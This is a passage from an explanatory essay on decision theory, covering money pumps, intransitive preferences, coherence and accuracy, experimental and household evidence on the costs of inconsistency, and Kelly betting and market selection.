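Russell and Wefald stopped the regress with an approximation. They judged each computation as though the agent would act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation but can miss useful combinations. Suppose the second insurance policy has two clauses, each of which will move your $90 estimate up or down by $8. Reading either clause alone could not bring the estimate above $100. Reading both gives a one-in-four chance that the estimate rises to $106, so it is worth 0.25 × $6 = $1.50 before costs, but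 an agent that considers one computation at a time would read neither.

The regress is less serious if someone can choose the procedure once and use it many times. A bank that spends $10,000 designing a lending rule and applies it to 100,000 loans has spent ten cents a loan. Even an imperfect rule can be better than assessing every loan from first principles. Reusing a procedure helps agents that face many similar decisions, but not someone choosing a career or a house.

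Within a month of publishing his theorem on independence, Armstrong gave a different reason for using expected utility even where a money pump is unlikely. An agent that uses one decision theory when it is safe and another when it is in danger has to keep checking which situation it is in. He thought combining two theories was difficult enough that it would usually be better to use expected utility throughout.

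We can add watching for pumps to the earlier comparison between L, the average loss to pumps per decision, and k, the cost per decision of staying consistent. Let m be the cost per decision of watching, and g the fraction of pumps that still succeed. Using shortcuts while watching for pumps is cheaper than full consistency if m + g × L is less than k. Suppose a pump takes $60 once in a thousand decisions. If watching costs two cents a decision and stops half the pumps, it reduces the total cost per decision from six cents to five. If watching costs four cents, the total is seven, and the agent would do better not to watch. Armstrong's argument therefore works only when watching is expensive and consistency is cheap, and Sempere and Camara give reasons to doubt that consistency is cheap in complicated problems.

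Armstrong was also willing to use a rule other than expected-value maximisation for rare, extreme gambles that nobody could turn into a pump and that would not average out over a lifetime. He suggested asking whether pumps are still easy to avoid just by watching for them. A threshold based on stake size, like Sempere's distinction between large and small projects, requires very little monitoring, but a trader who knows the threshold can keep every trade just below it.

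## When a shortcut that breaks the axioms does better

An agent that uses a shortcut may make worse ordinary choices as well as losing money to traders, so a fair comparison has to count both. Suppose, as an illustration, that full expected-value calculation costs $2.00 a decision in time and effort. A shortcut takes only $0.10 of effort, but it leads to choices that are worse by $0.50 on average, and it loses $20 whenever a trader exploits it. If traders exploit a fraction f of the agent's decisions, the shortcut costs, in dollars per decision:

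0.10 + 0.50 + 20f

This is less than $2.00, so the shortcut is cheaper, as long as traders exploit fewer than 7% of decisions (f < 0.07).

The threshold is much lower if a trader can repeat the pump. If he can run it five times before the agent stops, each exploited decision costs the agent $100, and the threshold falls to 1.4%. If the agent never stops, a single trader could take everything it has.

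Learning raises the threshold. Suppose a trader tries the same trick in 20 of 100 decisions, but the agent falls for it only once. The shortcut then costs $60 plus $20 for the one loss, compared with $200 for calculation. The agent could fall for seven different tricks, once each, and still do no worse than if it had calculated. The 7% threshold therefore applies only to new tricks, however often traders repeat the old ones. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig) reviews experiments in which people quickly learned to avoid such losses. But f may also rise over time, because a trader who makes $20 from each success has a reason to look for more agents that use the shortcut.

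The example assumes that calculation leads to better ordinary choices. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, thinks the axioms can guide us only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence. Savage thought that even planning a picnic was not a small world. Outside small worlds, Gigerenzer argues, a shortcut that suits its environment can do well even if it breaks the axioms. If the shortcut's choices in the example were better by $0.50 instead of worse, the threshold would be 12%.

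### Buying a car

Thorstad (2024) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time and attention often have to choose between good decisions and coherent ones, which satisfy requirements such as transitivity. His claim is about how methods of deciding perform on average, so a single decision may be both good and coherent.

One of his examples is a person buying a car. She could compare cars by their most important feature and use the next feature only to break exact ties. If all the cars are automatics and price comes next, she will buy the cheapest, even if one that costs $10 more is far safer. She can improve this rule by ignoring price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. But suppose she then compares these cars two at a time:

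| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A costs only $400 more than B, so she looks at safety and prefers A. B costs only $800 more than C, so she again looks at safety and prefers B. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C without looking at safety. Her preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

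These choices do not fit any trade-off between money and safety. Her first choice implies that going from 2.5 to 4 stars is worth more than $400 to her, and her second implies that going from 1 to 2.5 stars is worth more than $800. Going from 1 to 4 stars should then be worth more than $1,200, but she refuses to pay $1,200 for it.

A dealer who took cars back at full price could exploit her. Starting with C, she would pay the $800 price difference for B plus a fee of just under $200, because the total would be less than $1,000. She would then pay the $400 difference for A plus a fee of just under $600. Finally, she would return to C for a fee of $200, since she would still save $1,000. The price differences cancel out, so a full round would cost her almost $1,000 in fees.

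A round costs the buyer at most about as much as the price difference she is willing to ignore, and this holds for any three cars that produce a cycle in this way. If she ignored only differences under $100, a round would cost her at most about $100, but she would also miss more chances to buy a much safer car for slightly more money.

She is unlikely to meet such a dealer. If she sees all three cars at once, her rule eliminates A for its price and then C for its safety rating, so she buys B.

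She could also avoid the cycle by valuing each star at, say, $500, and subtracting the price. That would rank A first, C second and B third, and the arithmetic would take a minute. Thorstad replies that considering all the relevant information is often infeasible, and he doubts that a quick fix could avoid the cycle without much more effort or less accuracy. His reply is more convincing for a choice with thirty features than for one with two.

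A shortcut can also make judgements more accurate while making them intransitive. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger from a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable. If he stops at the first clue that favours one city, his judgements will be transitive, but one unusual clue can mislead him. If he waits until one city is two clues ahead, he will probably be right more often. But he may then judge that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, and at least one of these must be false.

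In these examples, the incoherence comes from using different amounts of information in different comparisons, but it can also come from using more than one method of choosing. Thorstad imagines a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, chooses the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. The muesli gradually gets smaller and more expensive. One week she compares the cereals again and switches to granola, although neither has changed since the week before. A trader who charged her ten cents to swap granola for muesli one week, and ten cents to swap back the next, would make twenty cents. But if she never reconsidered, she would keep buying what is now the worse cereal.

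In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad suggests that this trade-off helps explain why humans, the most sophisticated animals, also seem to be the least coherent. His examples show how better methods can produce cycles, but he does not measure how much better the resulting decisions are or how much money a trader could take by exploiting the cycles.

### Noise in the decision

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, give a reason why a rule that produces cycles might be more accurate than one that adds everything up. In their model, called selective integration, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each, but adds only part of the score for whichever option is worse on that attribute.

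Suppose a manager uses this rule to compare job candidates, and gives the weaker candidate half his score each time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

When she compares A with B, she halves A's score for intelligence, which gives him 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5. She halves B's other two scores, which gives him 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. So she prefers A to B. The same arithmetic makes her prefer B to C and C to A, although all three have the same true total.

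This rule can help if the running totals are noisy. Suppose candidate X scores 5, 4 and 6, and candidate Y scores 4, 5 and 3. Their true totals are 15 and 12. If random error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 6 points, the manager correctly chooses X about 69% of the time. With selective integration, the totals become 13 and 8.5. The gap grows from 3 points to 4.5 while the noise stays the same, so she chooses X about 77% of the time.

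The rule can also narrow the gap, which would shrink from 3 points to 2 if X had scored 9, 3 and 3 and Y had scored 4 on everything. But the better candidate usually wins on more attributes, so the rule widens the gap more often than it narrows it. In the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, counting every score in full was best when there was no noise in the running totals. As this noise increased, the best rule discounted the weaker scores more heavily. Noise in the scores themselves had the opposite effect, because it made winning on an attribute a less reliable sign of the better option.

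They also ran four experiments with 93 participants, who watched two series of bars and chose the one that was taller on average. In the first experiment, some series had equal averages but were arranged in a cycle, like the three candidates. People chose the series that won more of the individual comparisons 61% to 63% of the time. The effect was similar when the bars appeared more slowly, so haste alone doesn't explain it. In the fourth experiment, 11 of 21 participants had statistically significant cycles in their majority choices. In all four experiments, people whose choices implied more noise in their running totals seemed to discount losing scores more heavily.

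This correlation fits the idea that people discount weaker scores to compensate for noise, but the evidence that doing so improves accuracy comes from the simulations. The experiments did not compare the earnings of consistent and inconsistent participants. The options in the cycles were equally good, so choosing inconsistently among them lost participants nothing. The argument also depends on people being unable to amplify both options' scores until the noise no longer matters. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that strong enough amplification might do better, but they think the brain's limited energy and computing capacity rule it out.

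Only three of the 21 participants failed a stricter test of transitivity. The results differ because a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when each of their rankings is transitive. Suppose someone switches at random between the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. The stricter test counts only cycles too strong to arise this way, and Tsetsos and colleagues argue that it can miss real cycles.

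Later researchers have worked on separating the two. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model* connects selective integration to probabilistic models of transitive preference. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times as well as choices to distinguish genuine cycles from noise. A 2026 talk, *Noise and Bias*, proposes that people combine imprecise value maximisation with simpler shortcuts, so their errors come from both. The distinction may matter little to a trader, who can exploit someone who switches rankings at random just as he can exploit an agent that tosses coins.

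### A forager with a second chance

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that strategies that maximise an animal's fitness can produce cyclic choices, so natural selection may not eliminate them. The result depends on the options an animal does not choose now but could choose later, because these can act as insurance against a run of bad luck.

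An invented example shows how this can happen. An animal has two days to find two units of food, or it will starve. Two patches are available, and it can visit either one each day. The possible patches are:

| Patch | Chance of no food | Chance of one unit | Chance of two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the available patches are A and C, and the animal starts at A. It has a 10% chance of finding all the food it needs on the first day. It has a 70% chance of finding one unit, in which case it should return to A, where it has an 80% chance of finding at least one more. If it finds nothing, it should try C, where it has a 50% chance of finding two units. Its chance of survival is:

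0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.76

If the other patch were B instead of C, the last term would be 0.20 × 0.35, and the total would be 0.73. The same method gives the other results:

| Available patches | Survival if it starts at the first | Survival if it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 73.5% | B |
| B and C | 74.5% | 75% | C |
| A and C | 76% | 75% | A |

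An animal that maximises its chance of survival will therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. The differences are small, but an animal that always used a fixed ranking to choose its first patch would do worse with at least one of the three pairs.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, extended this kind of result to an animal that maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. Its prey take different amounts of time to handle, and each type may appear or disappear. The best choice depends on which prey are available now and which are likely to be available later. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result does not require any change in the animal's state.

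In the patch example, every choice is the best one available. But selection can also preserve a rule that sometimes leads to bad choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) note in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that such choices may be side effects of a rule that performs well overall, as with the car buyer.

### Describing the options differently

A defender of transitivity can reply that these cycles appear only because we have described the options incompletely. This is correct for the forager, which is choosing between whole plans, such as "start at A and try C if that fails" and "start at C and try again if that fails". Each plan has one overall probability of survival, so the animal's ranking of plans is transitive.

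Suppose a trader tried to exploit the forager by letting it use only one patch for both days and offering to swap that patch for another. The forager's chance of survival would be 68% with A, 70% with B and 75% with C. It would prefer C to B and B to A, so the trader could not lead it round a cycle.

Biologists often include the animal's state in the description. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as the option's own properties. A hungry animal and a well-fed one may choose differently without being inconsistent. But the forager starts in the same state in all three comparisons, so the description also has to include which patches it can use the next day.

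The reply is weaker for the car buyer. We could describe C chosen over A as a different option from C rejected for B, but it is the same car at the same price. We could also include the effort of deciding, since she chose C over A without looking up any safety ratings. If looking them up would take time she values at five dollars, this might explain why she did not bother, but it does not justify losing almost $1,000 in fees.

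Thorstad considers the similar reply that the cereal shopper's preferences changed between the two weeks. He answers that she had not acquired a new taste or learned anything new about the cereals. He also finds it psychologically unconvincing to insist that the date itself changed her preferences, or that this week's granola is a different option from last week's, since the shopper herself may say that the date is irrelevant.

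The manager wants the candidate with the highest total, so she has no reason to care how many attributes he won against a particular rival. But when her totals are noisy, selective integration gives her better candidates on average, so she may have good reason to use it. She would then be rational in Good's type II sense, even though her choices form a cycle.

As with Maurice's holidays, we could remove any cycle by treating every difference in context as a new option. The three comparisons between A, B and C would then involve six options, such as "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". No option would appear in more than one comparison, so the axiom would have no chain of preferences to apply to. We could then fit any choices by giving every chosen option a utility of 1 and every rejected option 0.

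The axiom therefore needs some limit on which differences count. One test is whether the agent would give up anything for the difference itself. The forager would give up something to have C in reserve, because this raises its chance of survival from 68% to 76% when its other patch is A. The car buyer would pay nothing to have C compared with A rather than with B. With this limit, transitivity still rules out the buyer's cycle, but we can't apply the axiom without knowing what the agent cares about.

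As with the mother's coin toss, a new description doesn't change which trades the agent accepts, so it matters more for whether the agent counts as rational than for how wealthy it is.

### How incoherent an agent is

The break-even calculation depends on how much an agent can lose, as well as on whether it can be exploited. Most work on degrees of incoherence concerns probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives rain and no rain a 60% chance each, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. If she had given each a 55% chance, she would have lost only 10 cents. Larger bets would increase her loss without making her any more incoherent, so a measure of incoherence has to compare the loss with the size of the bets.

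As Thorstad recounts, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane extended the traditional argument about sure losses to support approximate coherence for agents that cannot be fully coherent. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel did the same for arguments about accuracy. We can measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by adding up the squared difference between each of her probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

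| Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Sure loss on two $1 tickets | Inaccuracy, whether or not it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20 cents | 0.52 |
| 55% | 55% | 10 cents | 0.505 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 0.50 |

Moving towards 50% for each makes her more accurate whatever the weather turns out to be. Staffel shows that this holds for various ways of measuring inaccuracy and distance, as long as the forecaster moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent probabilities.

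She could also become coherent by moving to 90% for rain and 10% for no rain. The trader could no longer make her lose for certain, but if it stayed dry, her inaccuracy would be 1.62, about three times what it was before. In a more serious example from Arkes and colleagues, someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, and would lose 0.9 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. But a belief like the first person's led the South African government to delay treatment, which caused an estimated 330,000 deaths.

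These results seem to conflict with Thorstad's trade-off, because they imply that an incoherent forecaster can always become more accurate by becoming more coherent. Thorstad answers that they compare finished sets of probabilities and ignore how the forecaster arrived at them. To produce more coherent probabilities, she may have to use a simpler method or consider less information, which could make the probabilities less accurate.

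Becoming more coherent is therefore most likely to help when an agent can correct its answers after reaching them. The forecaster can divide each of her two probabilities by their sum in a few seconds, which removes the sure loss and improves her accuracy. But she first has to notice that they conflict, which is easy with two probabilities side by side and much harder with hundreds of judgements made months apart.

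## What experiments and household data show about losses

A shortcut's cost depends partly on how much money people lose when traders exploit its inconsistencies. Arkes and colleagues looked for published evidence of such losses by searching an index of academic articles for "money pump" or "Dutch book" (a set of bets that together guarantee a loss), combined with words for transitivity and its violation. They checked the titles and abstracts of all 107 results, and read the whole article if it seemed to test whether traders could keep exploiting people with intransitive preferences. They found no one who had become a money pump through cyclic choices among three or more options.

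Very few researchers have tried to pump people, so this is not a record of 107 failed attempts. Arkes and colleagues found much the same when they looked at other inconsistencies. For example, some people change their preference between two options when a third becomes available, but none of the 200 publications the team found on this showed that it left anyone worse off. The team also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought that one, an experiment, deserved a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets as though two events together were more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found similar results with real payoffs, but neither experiment tested whether people would keep making the mistake if a trader exploited it.

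Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence of costs doesn't show that there are no costs. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have found none and struggled to publish the result.

### Trading people round a preference reversal

The best evidence concerns preference reversal, in which people rank two bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used these two bets in 1971:

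| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone says that she would sell the safe bet for $3 and the long shot for $5. A trader can exploit her in three steps:

1. He sells her the long shot for $5.
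2. He offers her the safe bet in exchange for it, and she accepts because she would rather play the safe bet.
3. He buys the safe bet from her for $3.

She now has no bet and $2 less than she started with. The first step assumes that she would pay as much for the long shot as she would sell it for. If she would pay only $3.50, the trader makes 50 cents, and if she would pay less than $3, he makes nothing.

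Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversal and related inconsistencies, but only four tested whether these inconsistencies cost people money. The four were experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), Chu and Chu (1990), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), and Cherry and Shogren (2007).

| Experiment | What happened when traders exploited reversals |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | The average loss per reversal fell by 39%, but reversals, which were already uncommon, did not become rarer |
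| Chu and Chu | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades; in a group with no limit on trades, they fell from 55 to 1 after three |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | The reversal rate fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and to below 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | After three rounds, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences |

In three of the four experiments, most people stopped reversing their preferences after a few losses. In the fourth, they kept reversing them but lost less each time, which is what would happen if they had moved their prices for the two bets closer together.

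Practice without these losses has had mixed effects. Cox and Grether found that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds of choices with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. A trader could exploit these people with the same three steps, swapping the two bets.

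The experiments with traders also made learning unusually easy, because the same kind of trade came up repeatedly and people could see which trade caused each loss. Someone who takes out a mortgage every ten years gets much less practice, and may never find out that another lender would have charged less.

### Putting a price on inconsistent shopping

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much a trader could make from inconsistencies in ordinary shopping. Their money pump index expresses this amount as a share of what the shopper spends.

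Suppose a shopper buys packets of coffee and tea in two months with different prices:

| Month | Coffee price | Tea price | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $4 | 3 coffee, 1 tea | $22 | $18 |
| 2 | $4 | $6 | 1 coffee, 3 tea | $22 | $18 |

She paid $4 more to get the basket with more coffee in month 1, and $4 more to get the basket with more tea in month 2. If she always prefers having more money left over, no single ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

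If the prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each basket when it costs $18 and sell it to her when she would pay $22. He makes $4 on each basket, or $8 on total spending of $44, so the index is about 18%. In general, if she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the trader's profit is:

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)

Here p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The index divides this profit by her total spending, p · x + p′ · x′.

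Echenique and colleagues used checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city to study 494 households' food purchases over two years from June 1991. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households, or 80%, were inconsistent at least once. A typical inconsistency was worth about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. But inconsistencies were rare, and the average household was inconsistent in only about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods.

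Even these may not be real inconsistencies. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices because they could not see every available coupon, and they could not rule out that the resulting price errors explained all the violations. However, their test tends to miss real inconsistencies. It identified about 5% of the violations as too large for price errors to explain only once they assumed errors a fifth as large. A household might also buy differently because it has guests or still has coffee in the cupboard.

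The number of inconsistent households is also a poor measure of irrationality. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the test, so by this measure random shoppers would have looked much more rational than the real ones.

The index can be hard to calculate. With 26 periods, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those involving up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in their comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that computing a household's mean or median index is impractical for large datasets. A trader would not need to compute the index, though, because checking pairs of periods was enough to find 395 of the 396 inconsistent households.

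The trader would have more trouble predicting what each household was going to buy and at what prices. Echenique and colleagues call him a fictional character, and they measured possible losses rather than actual ones. The amount also depends on how we define a money pump. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses two definitions, which correspond to different kinds of utility maximisation.

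### When inconsistent people earned more

*Inconsistency Pays?* (Berg, Eckel and Johnson, 2010) compared the earnings of consistent and inconsistent people in an experiment. It gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices about whether to wait for a payment and 32 choices between gambles. Most people violated expected utility theory, for example by seeking risk in one choice and avoiding it in another. Most were also inconsistent about time. Someone might refuse to wait a month for an extra $10 if the wait began today, but agree to the same wait if it began later. Economists often treat this as irrational, though it doesn't violate the VNM axioms.

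Both kinds of inconsistent people had higher expected earnings than consistent people. To see how this could happen, suppose people make ten choices between $50 now and $60 later. Someone who never waits gets $500, someone who always waits gets $600, and an inconsistent person who waits half the time gets $550. If eight in ten consistent people never wait, consistent people get $520 on average, less than the inconsistent person's $550. But those who never wait may be happy to give up $100 to have their money sooner.

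Berg, Eckel and Johnson report that most of their consistent subjects were consistently impatient or consistently risk-averse. These subjects may have got what they wanted, like the agent who took a sure £100 instead of a gamble worth £200 on average. Total earnings are therefore a poor measure of how well the subjects chose by their own standards.

Differences in risk-taking do not fully explain the result, because inconsistent people still earned more after Berg, Eckel and Johnson controlled for risk and for social and economic differences. People who were inconsistent about time also earned more on the gambles, which involved no waiting. But no trader tried to exploit the inconsistent people, so the experiment does not show how they would have done against one. Berg, Eckel and Johnson say their results do not prove that such people are generally better off.

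Consistent beliefs can be badly wrong, as in the HIV example, but they might still be more accurate on average. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* by interviewing 133 people at a large economics conference, almost all of them economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. If 3% of men have the disease and 6% test positive, the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer must be half the test's detection rate (the chance that a man with cancer tests positive). Someone who puts the detection rate at 80% and the chance of cancer after a positive result at 40% is therefore consistent.

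The economists who gave consistent answers were no more accurate about the risks of prostate cancer than the others, and inconsistency had no detectable effect on whether men had taken the test. The survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a correlation of one-third between consistency and accuracy, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

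The strongest evidence that consistent people are richer comes from the Netherlands. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that people whose choices in an experiment were one standard deviation more consistent had 15% to 19% more household wealth.

Choi and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. The number of points a person could add to one account by giving up a point in the other varied from choice to choice. At the end, the computer picked one choice and one account at random, and the person was paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

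They tested whether a complete and transitive ranking could explain all of a person's choices. If it could not, they calculated how much they would have to shrink the person's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. A fully consistent person scores 1. The shopper with the coffee and tea would score 18/22, or about 0.82, because each of her $22 budgets would have to shrink to $18. The average score was 0.88, and people who were younger, had higher incomes or had more education tended to score higher.

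The main wealth analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person most involved in managing each household's finances. It controlled for income, education, occupation, age, sex, children and whether the person had a partner. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, not counting pensions. The estimate is imprecise, and the standard error implies a 95% range from about 3% to about a third.

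Choi and colleagues then added controls, including past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. The estimate changed little, so these factors do not seem to explain the relationship. Patience could still matter, because patient people tend to save more, but the researchers had no direct measure of it and included conscientiousness partly as an indirect one.

People who reason well may be both more consistent and better at managing money. Choi and colleagues had scores on a three-question reasoning test for some participants. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for the score somewhat reduced the estimated effect of consistency. A short test cannot capture all the relevant abilities, so the remaining association could reflect differences in reasoning. Wealth could also affect consistency, since someone with investments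 has more practice at dividing money between risky accounts.

Choi and colleagues interpret their score as a sign of general decision-making ability. This is plausible, but it does not imply that making a poor person's choices more consistent would make that person richer. The less consistent households were less likely to own a home, which had large tax advantages in the Netherlands, and they seem to have kept more of their wealth in low-return bank accounts. Choi and colleagues did not find that traders had exploited these households, which may have missed good opportunities without ever losing money to a pump.

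The results also give little evidence about whether people should calculate expected values. Someone who always puts every point in the same account gets a perfect score, as does someone who always divides the points equally. Choi and colleagues point out that people may be consistent because they use a simple rule. Their test does not require the independence axiom, so a person can pass it without maximising expected utility.

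### Frequency, size and persistence

Inconsistent choices are common, but none of these researchers measured how often traders exploit them outside the laboratory. We can use the grocery data to estimate how much a well-informed trader could take. If an average household had three inconsistent pairs of periods, and the trader took 6% of its spending in each pair, the household would lose about $77 over two years, or about 1.4% of the roughly $5,500 it would spend on food. Avoiding this loss would be worthwhile only if it took less than about $3 worth of time and effort every four weeks.

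Larger purchases could lead to larger losses and give people fewer chances to learn. In the laboratory, most people who lost money through preference reversals stopped after a few rounds, so there is little evidence that a trader could keep exploiting someone who notices the losses. The Dutch study suggests that inconsistent people may still be poorer, but probably because they make worse decisions about things like housing and savings.

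## Whether maximisers grow richer in gambles and markets

The VNM axioms don't require an agent to want money, so an agent can satisfy all four and still end up with no money. For example, a hermit who satisfies them might care only about how many quiet mornings he has, and not need money to get them. If a trader offers him one more quiet morning for all his savings, he must accept, because he prefers the extra morning. If the trader asks for the savings and offers nothing in return, the hermit is indifferent and may hand them over. The trader hasn't exploited him in either case, because he has lost nothing he cares about.

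Money helps with most other goals, so few agents are as indifferent to it as the hermit. But even agents that always want more money can end up with very different amounts if their utility functions differ.

### A favourable bet, repeated

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and can bet any part of her money at even odds, as often as she likes, with a 60% chance of winning each time. If she maximises expected money, she stakes everything in every round. Each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so her expected wealth after ten rounds is $1.2¹⁰, or about $6.19, but there is a 99.4% chance that she has lost at least once and is broke.

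John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a different rule in 1956, which is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth rises by an average per round of:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

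This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. At that stake, g is 0.0201, so her wealth grows by about 2% a round.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth if she wins 60 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.20 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.50 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, because a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average. But a bettor who stakes 40% of her wealth on each bet will probably lose money in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour.

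The Kelly bettor is also a utility-maximising agent. As Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, puts it, the rule maximises expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. With this utility function, doubling one's money is equally valuable whether it means going from $1 to $2 or from $1,000 to $2,000. The difference between staking 20% and staking everything is therefore a difference between two utility functions. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor who could lose everything would accept no risk of it, however small, which breaks continuity. With a 20% stake, she never reaches zero.)

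### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years that not every long-term investor should follow Kelly's rule. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, criticised the belief that maximising growth at each stage also maximises, at least approximately, the expected utility of final wealth. In a 1979 paper, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he accepted that someone who follows the rule for long enough will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

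A more cautious bettor, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, maximises expected utility by staking about 10% in each round. The Kelly bettor has a 63% chance of being ahead of her after ten rounds, about 70% after 100 and about 94% after 1,000. But if they win only three of the first ten rounds, the Kelly bettor has 36 cents left and the cautious bettor has 64 cents. By the cautious bettor's utility function, avoiding such results is worth more than the extra growth. The bettor who stakes everything could similarly argue that the tiny chance of an enormous win makes up for almost certain ruin.

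*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) points out that Samuelson objected less to the mathematics than to the claim that everyone should follow the Kelly strategy. *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls the strategy "rather aggressive", and Ziemba, who defends it, lists very large bets in favourable short-term situations among its drawbacks. For example, a Kelly bettor with a 99% chance of winning at even odds stakes 98% of their wealth. The strategy's advantages include the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach large goals. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that it can take a very long time to beat other strategies when investments are risky, as many business ventures are, though a moderate number of rounds can be enough when risk is low.

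Kelly's result therefore favours logarithmic utility over other utility functions. An agent that obeys the axioms but has a different utility function will almost certainly fall behind the Kelly bettor eventually, and so might an agent that breaks the axioms.

### Who survives in a market

The bettor faced fixed odds and spent none of her winnings. In a market, the traders' own bets determine the odds, and each trader also decides how much to spend and save. In the 1950s, economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued for the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets eliminate irrational traders, who lose their money to rational ones.

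Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of it. Their companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), sets out a simple case with these assumptions:

- Markets are complete, so traders can buy a security that pays out in any possible state of the world.
- Every trader maximises expected utility, added up over time, with later utility counting for less.
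- Every trader is risk-averse and would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing.
- The total amount of goods stays between fixed limits.

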